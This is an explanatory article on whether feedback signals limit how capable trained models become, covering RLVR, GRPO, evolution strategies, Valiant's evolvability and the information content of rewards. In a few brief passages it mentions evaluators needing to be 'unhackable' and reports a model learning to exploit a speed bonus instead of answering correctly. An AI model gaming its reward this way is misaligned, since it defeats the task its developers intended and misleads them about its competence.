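# Whether training feedback limits how intelligent a machine-learning model can become

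## The claim, and four things "limit" can mean

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train the model by scoring its output, shifting the weights slightly in whatever direction raises the score, and repeating this, often millions of times. This cycle is the training loop, and whatever the developers use to score the output is the feedback signal. All the methods now in common use for training large models work this way, but researchers disagree about what follows from it. Some hold that a model cannot become more capable than its feedback signal can measure. Others answer that learners routinely surpass their teachers and tests.

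A model learning to solve equations receives 3x + 7 = 22 and answers x = 4. A short program puts 4 back into the equation, gets 19, and returns a score of 0. On another attempt the model answers x = 5, the program gets 22, and the score is 1. The training loop then changes the weights to make the steps that led to 5 more probable and the steps that led to 4 less probable. Each complete attempt, from question to final answer, is called a rollout. The checking program is a verifier, which is any procedure that judges whether an output is correct, such as a proof checker, a set of software tests or another model. The training distribution is the range of inputs and tasks that the training covers. If it contains only linear equations with one unknown and a small whole number for an answer, a quadratic lies outside it.

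### Three loops, and what supplies the signal

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token, a stage called pretraining. They split a vast amount of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. Given "3x + 7 = 22, so 3x =", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the next token in the text is "15", the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to "15". The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 0.11 if it was nine tenths. Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the training signal comes from the text, the model is trained to reproduce its errors too. Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, calls the method a type of imitation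 learning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, a language model that has not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning the model writes whole solutions of its own, and each solution earns a reward, a number measuring how good an answer or action is. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, write the aim for single-answer tasks as making this quantity as large as possible:

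$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mathcal{D},\; a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\left[\mathcal{R}(q, a)\right]$$

Here q is a question from the task set D, a is an attempt by the model π with weights θ, and R is the reward function, so the formula stands for the average reward over questions and attempts. R is the source of the training signal. It may be a program that compares the final answer with an answer key, which developers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In a review that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described RLVR as the major new training stage of 2025. R may instead be a second model trained to reproduce people's ratings, or an event in some environment, such as a won game. It can also combine sources. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* gives the example of a coding agent whose reward adds the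 number of tests passed to a reward model's score. Yang and colleagues point out that even under RLVR, people still influence training through the answer that somebody attached to each task.

Evolutionary search keeps many candidates at once and uses a score, called fitness, to select which ones survive and produce variants. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose candidates are computer programs. A language model rewrites some of the better programs, an evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the high scorers are used to produce the next round. The programs improve, but the language model that edits them does not change. The user normally writes the evaluator, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve cannot modify it. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) adds that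 the evaluator has to be "unhackable", meaning that no program should be able to score well without doing the task. Evolution can also act on a language model's own weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) made 30 copies of a model in each round, added random noise to each copy's weights, and scored the copies. They then shifted the original model's weights by the sum of the noise, with each copy's noise weighted by its score. The task was similar to equation solving, with problems such as using arithmetic to reach 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. One model with three billion weights went from 10.0% correct to 60.5%, using only a score for each complete answer.

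### The claim at its strongest

Suppose two versions of the equation solver would earn the same score on every equation in training, but only one of them could solve quadratics. The loop would not favour that version. The strongest form of the claim is that, in general, a loop can select for an ability only if that ability affects its signal.

Evolutionary biology has an exact version. The Price equation splits the change in the average value of a trait θ across a population into two parts:

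$$\Delta\bar{\theta} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, \theta) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta\theta)$$

Here w is relative fitness, the rate at which a variant multiplies compared with the average. The covariance is the change due to selection, and it is positive if variants with more of the trait tend to be fitter. The remaining term covers changes in the variants themselves between generations. Frank (2025) shows in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* that the same way of dividing up change, with a term added for noise, describes gradient descent (the step-by-step lowering of a loss) as well as natural selection.

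For example, suppose the solver has four equally common variants. Two strong variants score 9 out of 10 on the training equations and two weak ones score 3, so their relative fitness is 1.5 and 0.5 respectively. If one strong variant and one weak variant can also do quadratics, the covariance is zero and the share of variants with that skill stays at one half. If both strong variants can do quadratics and neither weak one can, the covariance is 0.25 and the share rises to three quarters, even though training included no quadratics.

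So the claim is right about selection, but it depends heavily on what "register" means. A signal registers an ability whenever the ability goes together with a higher score, even if nobody meant to test for it. The claim also does not address the equation's other term. When a language model rewrites a program, what it learned in pretraining goes into the new version before any evaluator scores it. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolutionary search in which the language model also runs its own experiments on a candidate between evaluations. On two design tasks, this search produced better programs than an otherwise identical one without the experiments, so selection on the score was not the only thing that affected how good the programs became.

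Different kinds of feedback capture different information. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) analyses a model at the very start of reinforcement learning, before training has changed its attempts. The reward can have a negligible effect along some directions of the model's internal representation, but training the model on written critiques of its attempts does move it in those directions. The analysis does not prove that this movement increases the reward.

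Frank says explicitly that his law is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. The same is true of the claim about selection, which can't be refuted largely because it doesn't specify how capable a model can become. Deriving a limit on intelligence from that claim takes a further step.

### Four readings

People take that step in at least four ways, which are easy to confuse because the word "limit" covers them all. Each can be true or false independently of the others. For example, how fast a model learns from feedback need not determine whether it has a ceiling or how low that ceiling is.

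One reading is that learning stops when the signal runs out. Once the model solves every equation in the set, all its attempts score 1 and training has no differences to select on. In a 2023 forum exchange about self-improving AI, one participant argued that reward gradients go to zero when the tasks are solved. This reading can be tested by holding the tasks and the scorer fixed, training until the score stops rising, and checking whether performance on other tasks stops rising too. The stopping point has no fixed relation to human ability. It is far below a mathematician's level for a set of school equations and might be far above it for a sufficiently hard set of problems.

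The worry about height is that a model's ability cannot exceed that of whoever supplies the training signal. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue bluntly that when an expert rates a system's proposals without waiting for the consequences, the result is usually "an impenetrable ceiling", because the system cannot discover strategies that the expert underrates. They do not extend this to all human feedback. For example, someone who eats a cake and reports that it was good has measured a result rather than predicted one from the recipe. Silver and Sutton propose using rewards that come from the environment itself, and point to AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

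Supplying the signal can require less skill than doing the task. Whoever writes the equation checker must be able to substitute a number, but need not know how to solve the equation. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* collects cases of this kind, such as a sudoku that takes an hour to solve and a moment to check. It also includes cases where checking is no easier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is about as much work as adding them, and a new diet takes one sentence to propose and years to verify. A fair test of the ceiling is to look for a task on which a model that learned only from certain people's signals outperforms those people, by a measure that does not depend on their judgement.

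The signal may also carry so little information that it only slows learning. Marking an answer "wrong" doesn't show which line of the working failed, whereas a worked solution corrects the model at every token. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) traces the difficulties of reinforcement learning to this difference. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) accepts that rewards are sparser than demonstrations but finds them cleaner, because a demonstration doesn't indicate which of its features matter to the task. Wei's "verifier's law", which makes the ease of training a system on a task proportional to how verifiable the task is, is also partly about speed, since Wei counts fast checking and low noise among the things that help. Karpathy, also quoted in Willison (2025), similarly wants a practice environment to allow a great many attempts. One test for slowness is to run the loop much longer and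 see whether the model reaches the level it would have reached sooner with a richer signal.

Finally, training may never start to build some skills, because no attempt at them scores above 0. If the solver makes a thousand attempts at a cubic and all of them are wrong, every attempt scores 0, even a near miss. Georgiev and colleagues report a milder form of this problem in AlphaEvolve, which excels where a smooth score lets the search improve in small steps and sometimes struggles elsewhere. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems that it solves at least once under unlimited resampling. Training expands capability if it adds a problem to that set, and improves efficiency if it makes the model solve a problem already in the set more often.

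No experimenter can supply "any number" of attempts. Taken literally, the phrase is also too generous, because a language model ordinarily gives every string of tokens some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts even a very poor model would eventually produce a correct solution. If the chance is one in a billion per attempt, the first success takes a billion attempts on average, and a loop that makes a million will almost certainly see none. In practice, experimenters fix a budget of attempts, and whether a skill looks unreachable or only very slow to appear depends on the size of that budget.

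### What counts as intelligence, and as human level

In this dispute, intelligence means performance across tasks, including tasks outside the training distribution. A solver that gets every linear equation right has nothing left to learn from its training loop, but it is still not very intelligent. This definition sets aside whether the model understands or experiences anything. Intelligence in this sense is hard to measure on a single scale because performance is so uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, calls the abilities of current systems "jagged". For example, models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, while systems of the same period still did worse in languages that were rare in their training data. It says a single metric probably cannot capture such uneven abilities.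 Wei expects the unevenness to last, with AI much stronger on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

"Beyond human level" therefore needs to refer to a specific task. AlphaEvolve improved on the best solution then known for several of the 67 mathematical problems that Georgiev and colleagues tried, which puts it beyond human level on those problems but doesn't show how it would do on others. Wei observes that such a search can be seen as overfitting to a single problem, which is harmless because that problem is the only one anyone wanted solved. It also matters which people the model is compared with. A pocket calculator multiplies better than anyone alive, but a model that beats the average adult at equations may still lose to a good student.

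## How a score changes a model, and when it stops doing so

A score of 1 or 0 does not indicate which of a model's billions of weights to change. Reinforcement learning gets that information from the model's own probabilities. Multiplying together the probabilities of all the tokens in an attempt gives the probability of the attempt as a whole. Calculus then shows how a small change to each weight would raise or lower that probability. A trainer can therefore make any attempt more or less likely, and the reward only has to settle which, and how strongly. The formula for doing this is the policy gradient ("policy" is the field's word for a model that chooses actions). Yang and colleagues write it as

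$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{A}(q,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid q)\right]$$

The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make attempt a at question q more likely. The factor before it, the advantage, compares the reward for that attempt with a baseline. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

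### From eight scores to one update

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second model that learns to predict rewards and is usually about as large as the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the AI company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which replaces this second model with an average. The model being trained attempts each question G times. The trainer scores the attempts, subtracts the group's mean score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is that attempt's advantage, which the basic version of GRPO applies to every token in the attempt.

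Suppose the equation solver from the previous section makes eight attempts at 3x + 7 = 22 and gets two right. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The advantages for other outcomes in a group of eight are as follows.

| Correct attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
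|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | no update |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | no update | none |

In the top and bottom rows every score equals the mean, so there is nothing to make more or less likely. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the standard deviation also sets the strength of the whole update. With right-or-wrong rewards, and before any of the usual safeguards against large steps, the update for one question is

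$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where k is the number of correct attempts, and the two barred terms are the average directions that favour the correct and the wrong attempts. An evenly split group gives the strongest push, and a unanimous one gives none.

When only one attempt in a group is correct, it gets a large weight, even if it was a lucky guess. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that the advantage of a correct attempt is the square root of the ratio of wrong attempts to correct ones. For one success in eight attempts, that is √7, or about 2.65. If the solver guessed x = 5 after muddled algebra, training makes the muddled algebra more likely too.

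The safeguards can also slow learning from rare successes. PPO and GRPO usually stop rewarding a rise in a token's probability once it passes 1.2 times its value at the start of the round. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, notes that a token with probability 0.01 can then rise only to about 0.012, while one at 0.9 is effectively unrestricted. Even if its probability rose by the full 20% every round, the rare token would need about 22 rounds to reach 0.5. DAPO raises the factor to 1.28, which cuts this to about 16 rounds.

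### Mastered tasks and unsolved tasks

If the model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that a group of eight contains both a success and a failure is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This is about 99% for p = 0.5. It falls to 7.7% for both p = 0.01 and p = 0.99, because the formula gives the same result when p and 1 − p are swapped. For p = 0.001 it is 0.8%, so a trainer would expect to collect about 125 groups, or a thousand attempts, before the model learned anything from that question.

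Such questions are common in practice. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that records how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight attempts would be all correct or all incorrect, as would 17% of groups of 64. The model solved 7.2% of the problems every time and never solved 4.0%. Bay and Yearick call this combined 11.2% irreducible, but that is too strong if it refers to the model's true chance of success. A problem that the model has a 1% chance of solving on each attempt has about a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts, so some of the 4.0% would probably be solved with a few hundred more.

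These figures describe a fixed model, but the proportions shift during training. The number of all-correct questions rose throughout DAPO's training run, so each batch contained fewer and fewer useful questions. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a case in which 85% of groups gave no update at the worst point of training.

The update rule treats mastered and unsolved questions identically, although the score can still rise only on the unsolved ones. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the share of questions with no correct attempt across training checkpoints and found that performance was lower when this share was larger. That correlation is weak evidence that missing updates caused the lower performance, since a weaker model fails more questions anyway.

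The training signal weakens when nearly all attempts fail because the rewards are only right or wrong, and replacing GRPO's group average would not fix this. A trainer could compare each attempt with a fixed standard, which would make eight wrong attempts all less likely, but this would provide little information about which answers to make more likely. On average over many attempts, any fixed baseline produces the same update, with a strength proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that an attempt is correct. At p = 0.001 that factor is about 250 times smaller than at p = 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces the gap to about sixteen times in large groups, but no choice of baseline removes it.

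An unsolved question can still become solvable, because the model uses the same weights for all questions. Learning to move a term across an equals sign in one equation may raise p on another that the model has never solved. DeepSeekMath's reinforcement learning used only questions related to two mathematics benchmarks, but the model also improved on all the other English and Chinese benchmarks in the evaluation. Bay and Yearick's simulated training run could not have shown this effect, since it gave each of its 6,000 questions a separate parameter. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls GRPO a "natural curriculum" because the updates concentrate on questions at the edge of the model's ability. The description fits as long as harder questions keep becoming solvable. If success on the solvable questions never carries over to the rest, training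 stops with the hard questions still unsolved.

### Zero error and the end of learning

A model that gets every training question right may still be learning, depending on how its answers are scored. In next-token prediction, the loss stays above zero even when the model's top choice is right, so training keeps changing the weights to lower it. With a 1-or-0 reward, a model whose eight answers are all correct has no higher reward to train towards. Many trainers also use weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero whether or not the model makes mistakes.

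In the best-known example, from 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks to fill in tables of arithmetic modulo a prime number (arithmetic that wraps round, as hours do on a clock). They showed a network half the entries of a division table and tested it on the other half. Within a thousand training steps the network had nearly memorised its half, but its answers on the other half were little better than guesses. It took between a hundred thousand and a million steps to get those right too. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

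Someone who judged by training accuracy would have stopped the experiment with more than 99% of the training still to come. The result comes from tiny networks on exact arithmetic, so it doesn't suggest that large language models generally behave this way. It does show that a model can keep learning after it stops making errors on the training set. Grokking also needed something to keep changing the weights after the last error. In reinforcement learning, the reward no longer does this once the model has mastered the questions. A GRPO run may include a penalty for moving away from the original model, which can still change the weights, but it pulls the model back towards the original.

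### Scoring whole models

Policy gradients give credit to particular attempts. Evolutionary training gives it to whole candidates, through random changes (mutation) and a choice by score (selection). In evolution strategies, a weighted average of the changes replaces the choice of a winner. Qiu and colleagues, whose 30-copy experiment appeared in the previous section, update the weights in this way:

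$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

Here N is the number of copies, the ε terms are the random changes to their weights, α sets the step size, and Z is each copy's score after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO uses the same standardisation, but here it compares models.

Suppose a model has a single weight and we make two copies, one with the weight raised by 1 and one with it lowered by 1. If the raised copy scores better, its Z is +1 and the other's is −1. Multiplying each copy's Z by its change in weight gives 1 × 1 and (−1) × (−1), which average to 1, so the weight goes up by α. With billions of weights, the same calculation applies to each one, and the effects of the other weights act as noise that partly averages out. The sum therefore estimates a gradient, the direction in which the average score near the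 current weights rises fastest, using only scores.

Evolution strategies work on a language model with only 30 copies, which is surprising because earlier experiments used 10,000 or more for networks a thousand times smaller. Qiu and colleagues also cite a theoretical prediction that the difficulty would grow with the square of the number of weights. On the same arithmetic puzzles, the three-billion-weight model reached 60.5% with evolution strategies, 32.5% with GRPO in groups of 30, and 20.1% with PPO. The most relevant result here is for their smallest model, which GRPO raised from 0.1% accuracy to 0.5% at best and evolution strategies raised to 14.4%.

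Missing updates would explain GRPO's failure on the small model. If every puzzle had a 0.1% chance of success, only about 3% of groups of 30 attempts would include a success and so produce an update. Evolution strategies use changed copies of the model, each of which differs from the original on every puzzle and may solve some that the original almost never solves. However, Qiu and colleagues did not isolate this cause, and the comparison is their own, on one kind of puzzle. Evolution strategies also produce no update when all the copies score the same.

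Other researchers have used the method where gradients are hard to use. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses it to train a model to report accurately whether it knows an answer. The score depends on how well two separate outputs, the answer and the report about it, agree, which is hard to express as an ordinary loss on single examples. *ESSAM* (2026) applies a variant to mathematical reasoning.

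### What a total score cannot find

How much could a process like this ever learn? Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, gave the question a precise form. An organism, or a program, has to respond correctly to many combinations of n yes-or-no conditions. Some ideal function f gives the best response to each combination x, and the candidate's actual responses form another function r. Writing "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, Valiant defines the candidate's performance as

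$$\mathrm{Perf}_f(r, D) = \sum_x f(x)\,r(x)\,D(x)$$

where D(x) is how often x occurs. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement half the time, and −1 for being wrong everywhere. In each generation an efficient procedure proposes a limited number of variants and tests each on a limited sample. If some are clearly better than the current candidate, one of them replaces it, and otherwise the replacement is one that is about as good. Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if this process gets close to any target in the class, from any starting point, with resources that grow only as a polynomial in n (such as n² or n³, as opposed to 2ⁿ). The key restriction is that selection sees each candidate's total and nothing about which cases it got right.

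This process works well for some targets. Suppose the ideal response is "yes" exactly when conditions 1 and 4 both hold, and all combinations of conditions are equally common. A candidate that always answers yes is right 25% of the time. Checking condition 1 alone raises this to 75%, and checking both raises it to 100%. Valiant proves that every target that requires all the conditions on a list to hold is evolvable when all combinations are equally common.

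With a parity function, by contrast, a guess that is partly right scores no better than one that is completely wrong. Suppose there are 20 input bits and a secret subset of them, say bits 3, 8 and 17. The answer is "yes" when an odd number of the bits in the subset are on. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible subsets, and every wrong one scores exactly 50%. A guess of bits 3 and 8, for example, gives the wrong answer whenever bit 17 is on, which is half the time. Any other wrong guess gives the wrong answer when an odd number of the bits that are in only one of the two subsets are on, which is also half the time. The score therefore can't guide the search, which takes about half a million guesses on average to find the secret subset.

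Candidates that aren't parity functions don't help much either. The squares of any candidate's correlations with all 1,048,576 parity functions add up to 1, so at most 100 of those functions can have a correlation with it of 0.1 or more, positive or negative. A test accurate to 0.1 therefore usually detects no correlation, and that result rules out only about 100 targets.

Labelled examples make the problem easy. Write each bit as 0 or 1, and let twenty unknowns record which bits are in the secret subset. Each example then gives one linear equation in those unknowns, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Thirty random examples determine the answer with a probability above 99.9%, and the elimination method from school algebra finds it in a few thousand steps. The examples could be the very ones on which the evolutionary process tested its candidates, so adding up the results destroyed the useful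 information. (The method does need clean labels, and a few wrong ones can ruin the elimination.)

Valiant's result is about how the number of subsets grows with the number of bits. A modern computer can try a million subsets quickly, but 100 bits have more than 10³⁰, while the algebra remains easy. Fidalgo and Ye (2025) ran a version of Valiant's process in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*. Parity evolved with 5 inputs, which have only 32 subsets, but fitness stayed flat with 10 to 50 inputs. The paper is inconsistent about how many generations and trials it used, so its results illustrate the theorem more than they add to it.

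Feldman proved in 2008, and restates in *Robustness of Evolvability*, that a class is evolvable if and only if a learner could learn it efficiently from correlational queries. In such a query, the learner names any function and receives an estimate of its correlation with the target. Angelino and Kanade report in *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* that polynomials of any fixed degree can evolve once outputs are numbers rather than yes or no. Feldman also shows that evolution becomes strictly more powerful when answers can be graded and fitness is measured by squared error. It can then learn anything learnable from statistical queries, which may ask for the average of any property of the labelled examples. Parity is beyond even statistical queries, because averages over the examples look nearly the same for almost every subset.

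### How far the limit reaches gradient descent

This result can apply to gradient descent. A training step computes a correction from each example but normally averages the corrections over a batch, and such an average is a statistical query. With a large batch and rounded numbers, the averages for different parity functions become indistinguishable, so the parity limit applies. But with a batch of one and enough decimal places, a step can store the details of a single example in the weights.

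In 2021 Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues proved that gradient descent can imitate any efficient method of learning from examples, including elimination, if the numerical precision is fine enough for the batch size. If the precision is too coarse, gradient descent can do no more than statistical queries allow. The first result relies on networks built specially for the imitation, so it does not show that ordinary training would discover elimination. The second assumes that the target could be any parity function. If the subset is known to have three bits, only 1,140 candidates remain.

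The theorem therefore limits only one narrow way of learning. Evolution strategies come close to it, because each copy of the model contributes only a total score. But Qiu and colleagues started from models already trained on a great deal of text, and most useful tasks have more structure than parity. The limit also disappears if the system proposing changes has access to the examples. A language model that rewrites programs, as in AlphaEvolve, could in principle write the elimination procedure if given thirty labelled examples.

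### Remedies and what they assume

The simplest remedy is to leave out questions whose attempts are all right or all wrong. DAPO does this and samples extra questions to fill the batch. Adding this step to its other changes raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. But in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), training with the filter did worse than training without it after accuracy peaked at around step 75. The paper suggests that the filter may remove a question's correct answers and leave the bad ones, but DAPO keeps or discards all the answers to a question together, so the cause is unclear.

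Filtering works only if the model can already answer enough of the questions correctly some of the time. To use a particular question, a trainer can keep sampling answers until at least one is right and one is wrong. By the formula in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), this takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average, where p is the chance of a right answer. That is 3 attempts at p = 0.5, about 100 at p = 0.01 and about 1,000 at p = 0.001. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists methods that instead get an update from a group whose answers all received the same score. One bases the update on the model's uncertainty at each token. This can show where the model was choosing between alternatives, but if every answer in the group is wrong, it can't show which alternative was right.

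Starting with easier tasks can turn an impractical search into a short one. In the parity example, suppose the first target is bit 3 alone, which can be found by testing the 20 single bits. The next target is bits 3 and 8, which can be found by testing the 20 ways of adding or removing one bit. A third stage adds bit 17, so the whole search takes at most 60 tests instead of half a million. Valiant suggests that biological evolution works through a series of such stages, each reachable from the last. Nobody has to plan the series in nature, but whoever set the stages in this example already knew the answer. Training on easier questions requires less knowledge, since a teacher may know that linear equations help with quadratics without having solved every quadratic. It still assumes that a person or procedure can put the tasks in a useful order and that skill carries over from one to the next.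 A later section covers the experiments on this.

Partial credit requires a way to recognise progress before success. DeepSeekMath tested a version where a second model scores each step of a solution, and each token's advantage is the sum of the standardised scores of the steps that finish after it. If the solver correctly reaches 3x = 15 and then divides badly, the first step can still earn credit. The scoring model can become less reliable as the solver improves, because the solver's attempts may stop resembling those the scoring model was trained on. DeepSeekMath therefore also tried retraining the scoring model on fresh attempts along with some old ones. For parity, accuracy can't provide partial credit, because a nearly correct subset is no more accurate than a random one.

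Shaped rewards add a score for something easier to measure, such as speed or brevity, which the designer assumes goes with doing the task better. If that assumption is wrong, GRPO's standardisation magnifies the harm. Suppose all eight attempts are wrong, but four of them get a bonus of 0.01 for finishing quickly. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.005, so the fast wrong answers get an advantage of +1 and the slow ones −1, just as if the fast answers had been correct and the slow ones wrong. *LightningRL* (2026), which rewards a language model for both accuracy and speed, reports that in groups with no correct answer the speed reward dominates, and the model often learns to exploit it.

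## How much information a signal carries

A reward of 1 or 0 conveys very little, and some people conclude that reinforcement learning can teach a model only a little. Their argument counts information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as which way a fair coin landed. Learning that an event of probability p has happened conveys log₂(1/p) bits, so a one-in-eight event conveys 3 bits and a certain event conveys none. For a pass/fail reward, the average over the two outcomes is

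$$H(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

where p is the model's chance of success. At p = 0.5 each reward conveys 1 bit. At p = 0.01 it conveys 0.08 bits on average, and at p = 0.001 only 0.011, because nearly every attempt fails and one more failure is no surprise. Showing the model the correct answer has the opposite pattern. The less likely the model was to produce that answer, the more bits it gets from seeing it. The table assumes a question with a single correct answer.

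| Chance of success | Bits per pass/fail reward | Bits from seeing the answer | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 6.6 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10 | 1,000 |

In the bottom row, the reward conveys 0.0114 bits per attempt, so a thousand attempts convey 11.4 bits, slightly more than seeing the answer once.

Most training may happen in the lower rows. If each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of training, a model that starts at one success in 100,000 attempts gets less than half a bit per attempt for the first four of its five tenfold steps. That assumption is rough, and with pass/fail rewards the early steps would probably take longer than the late ones. In practice, developers avoid most of these low success rates by starting from a base model that already succeeds fairly often. Self-play, in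 which a system competes with copies of itself, also avoids them, because an opponent of equal strength keeps the chance of winning near 50%.

### A million tokens for one bit

An attempt earns one reward however long it is, so the information per token falls as attempts get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates how far it falls in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). GPT-3 chose among about 50,000 possible tokens and GPT-4 among about 100,000, so specifying one takes about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is cuts this to about 11 bits. Late in pretraining, the model predicts the next token so well from the preceding text that the token conveys only about 3 bits. Ord checks that figure against GPT-4, assuming it had a trillion weights, which could store about 30 trillion bits, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. That gives a capacity of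 3 bits per token, though it does not show that training filled this capacity with useful information.

For reinforcement learning, Ord starts from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and about 23,000 in its second. One pass/fail reward for an attempt of that length comes to less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses that a model writes about a million tokens per attempt, which brings the rate below 1 bit per million. Pretraining's 3 bits per token would then be 30,000 times higher in the first case and 3 million times higher in the second. (Ord's own summary gives a range of 1,000 to 1,000,000.)

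Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits. A model may absorb less information than it receives, and rewards that give partial credit could carry more. A reward written as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. Bits also differ in value. Information about whether an attempt succeeded is always relevant to the task, but the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board has almost no value.

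Ord guesses that reinforcement learning can produce large gains from a signal with so little information because it teaches narrow tasks in depth. DeepMind's Go programs became far stronger than any human player but could not play noughts and crosses, and training its Atari system on one video game usually made another harder to learn. He expects a shortage of bits to leave a model with fewer abilities it wasn't trained for, rather than make it worse at the trained tasks. DeepSeekMath's gains on benchmarks outside its training questions, described in the previous section, count slightly against this, but those benchmarks were also mathematical.

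A shortage of bits might also mean that further gains take a lot more compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that raising a model's score on AIME from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. Letting the model use 100 times as much compute on each answer has the same effect. However, a low information rate cannot explain that difference by itself. If reinforcement learning always delivered a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute, every score would take 10,000 times as much compute to reach, but each further gain would need the same multiple of compute as before. That multiple grows only if the rate keeps falling during training, which would happen if attempts kept getting longer while still earning one bit each.

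Ord's data end with GPT-5, released in August 2025, and he had to infer how much compute some of the models used. He estimates that a gain as large as that between GPT generations would need about a million times as much reinforcement learning, and he concluded in November 2025 that such growth would soon be unaffordable. His argument is about cost, and he writes in the same article that reinforcement learning has taken systems past the human level before.

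### What a few bits can change

John Schulman and colleagues made a similar estimate to find out how many numbers a trainer has to adjust. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a model's weights and trains a much smaller set of extra ones. *LoRA Without Regret*, their paper from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that reinforcement learning absorbs about 1,000 times less information per token than training on correct answers. One of their runs used about 10,000 competition problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, its rewards could convey at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The smallest possible LoRA for their eight-billion-weight model had 3 million weights, more than enough to hold that information, and it learned as well as training the whole model did. They also calculate that the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model,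 conveyed at most 5.3 million bits.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* reduced the trained part much further, to 13 numbers totaling 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Fixed random matrices spread the effect of these numbers across the model. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised it to 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and imitation reached 84%.

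The 15-point gain may overstate how much the model's reasoning improved. For a second experiment, the same paper takes its starting scores from earlier work, where the same model scored 88% on GSM8K before training. Some of the gain in the first experiment may therefore come from how the researchers posed the questions or read the answers. The second experiment still found a substantial effect on harder problems, where training 13 numbers raised the model's AIME score from 3.3% to 16%, compared with 20% when every weight was trained.

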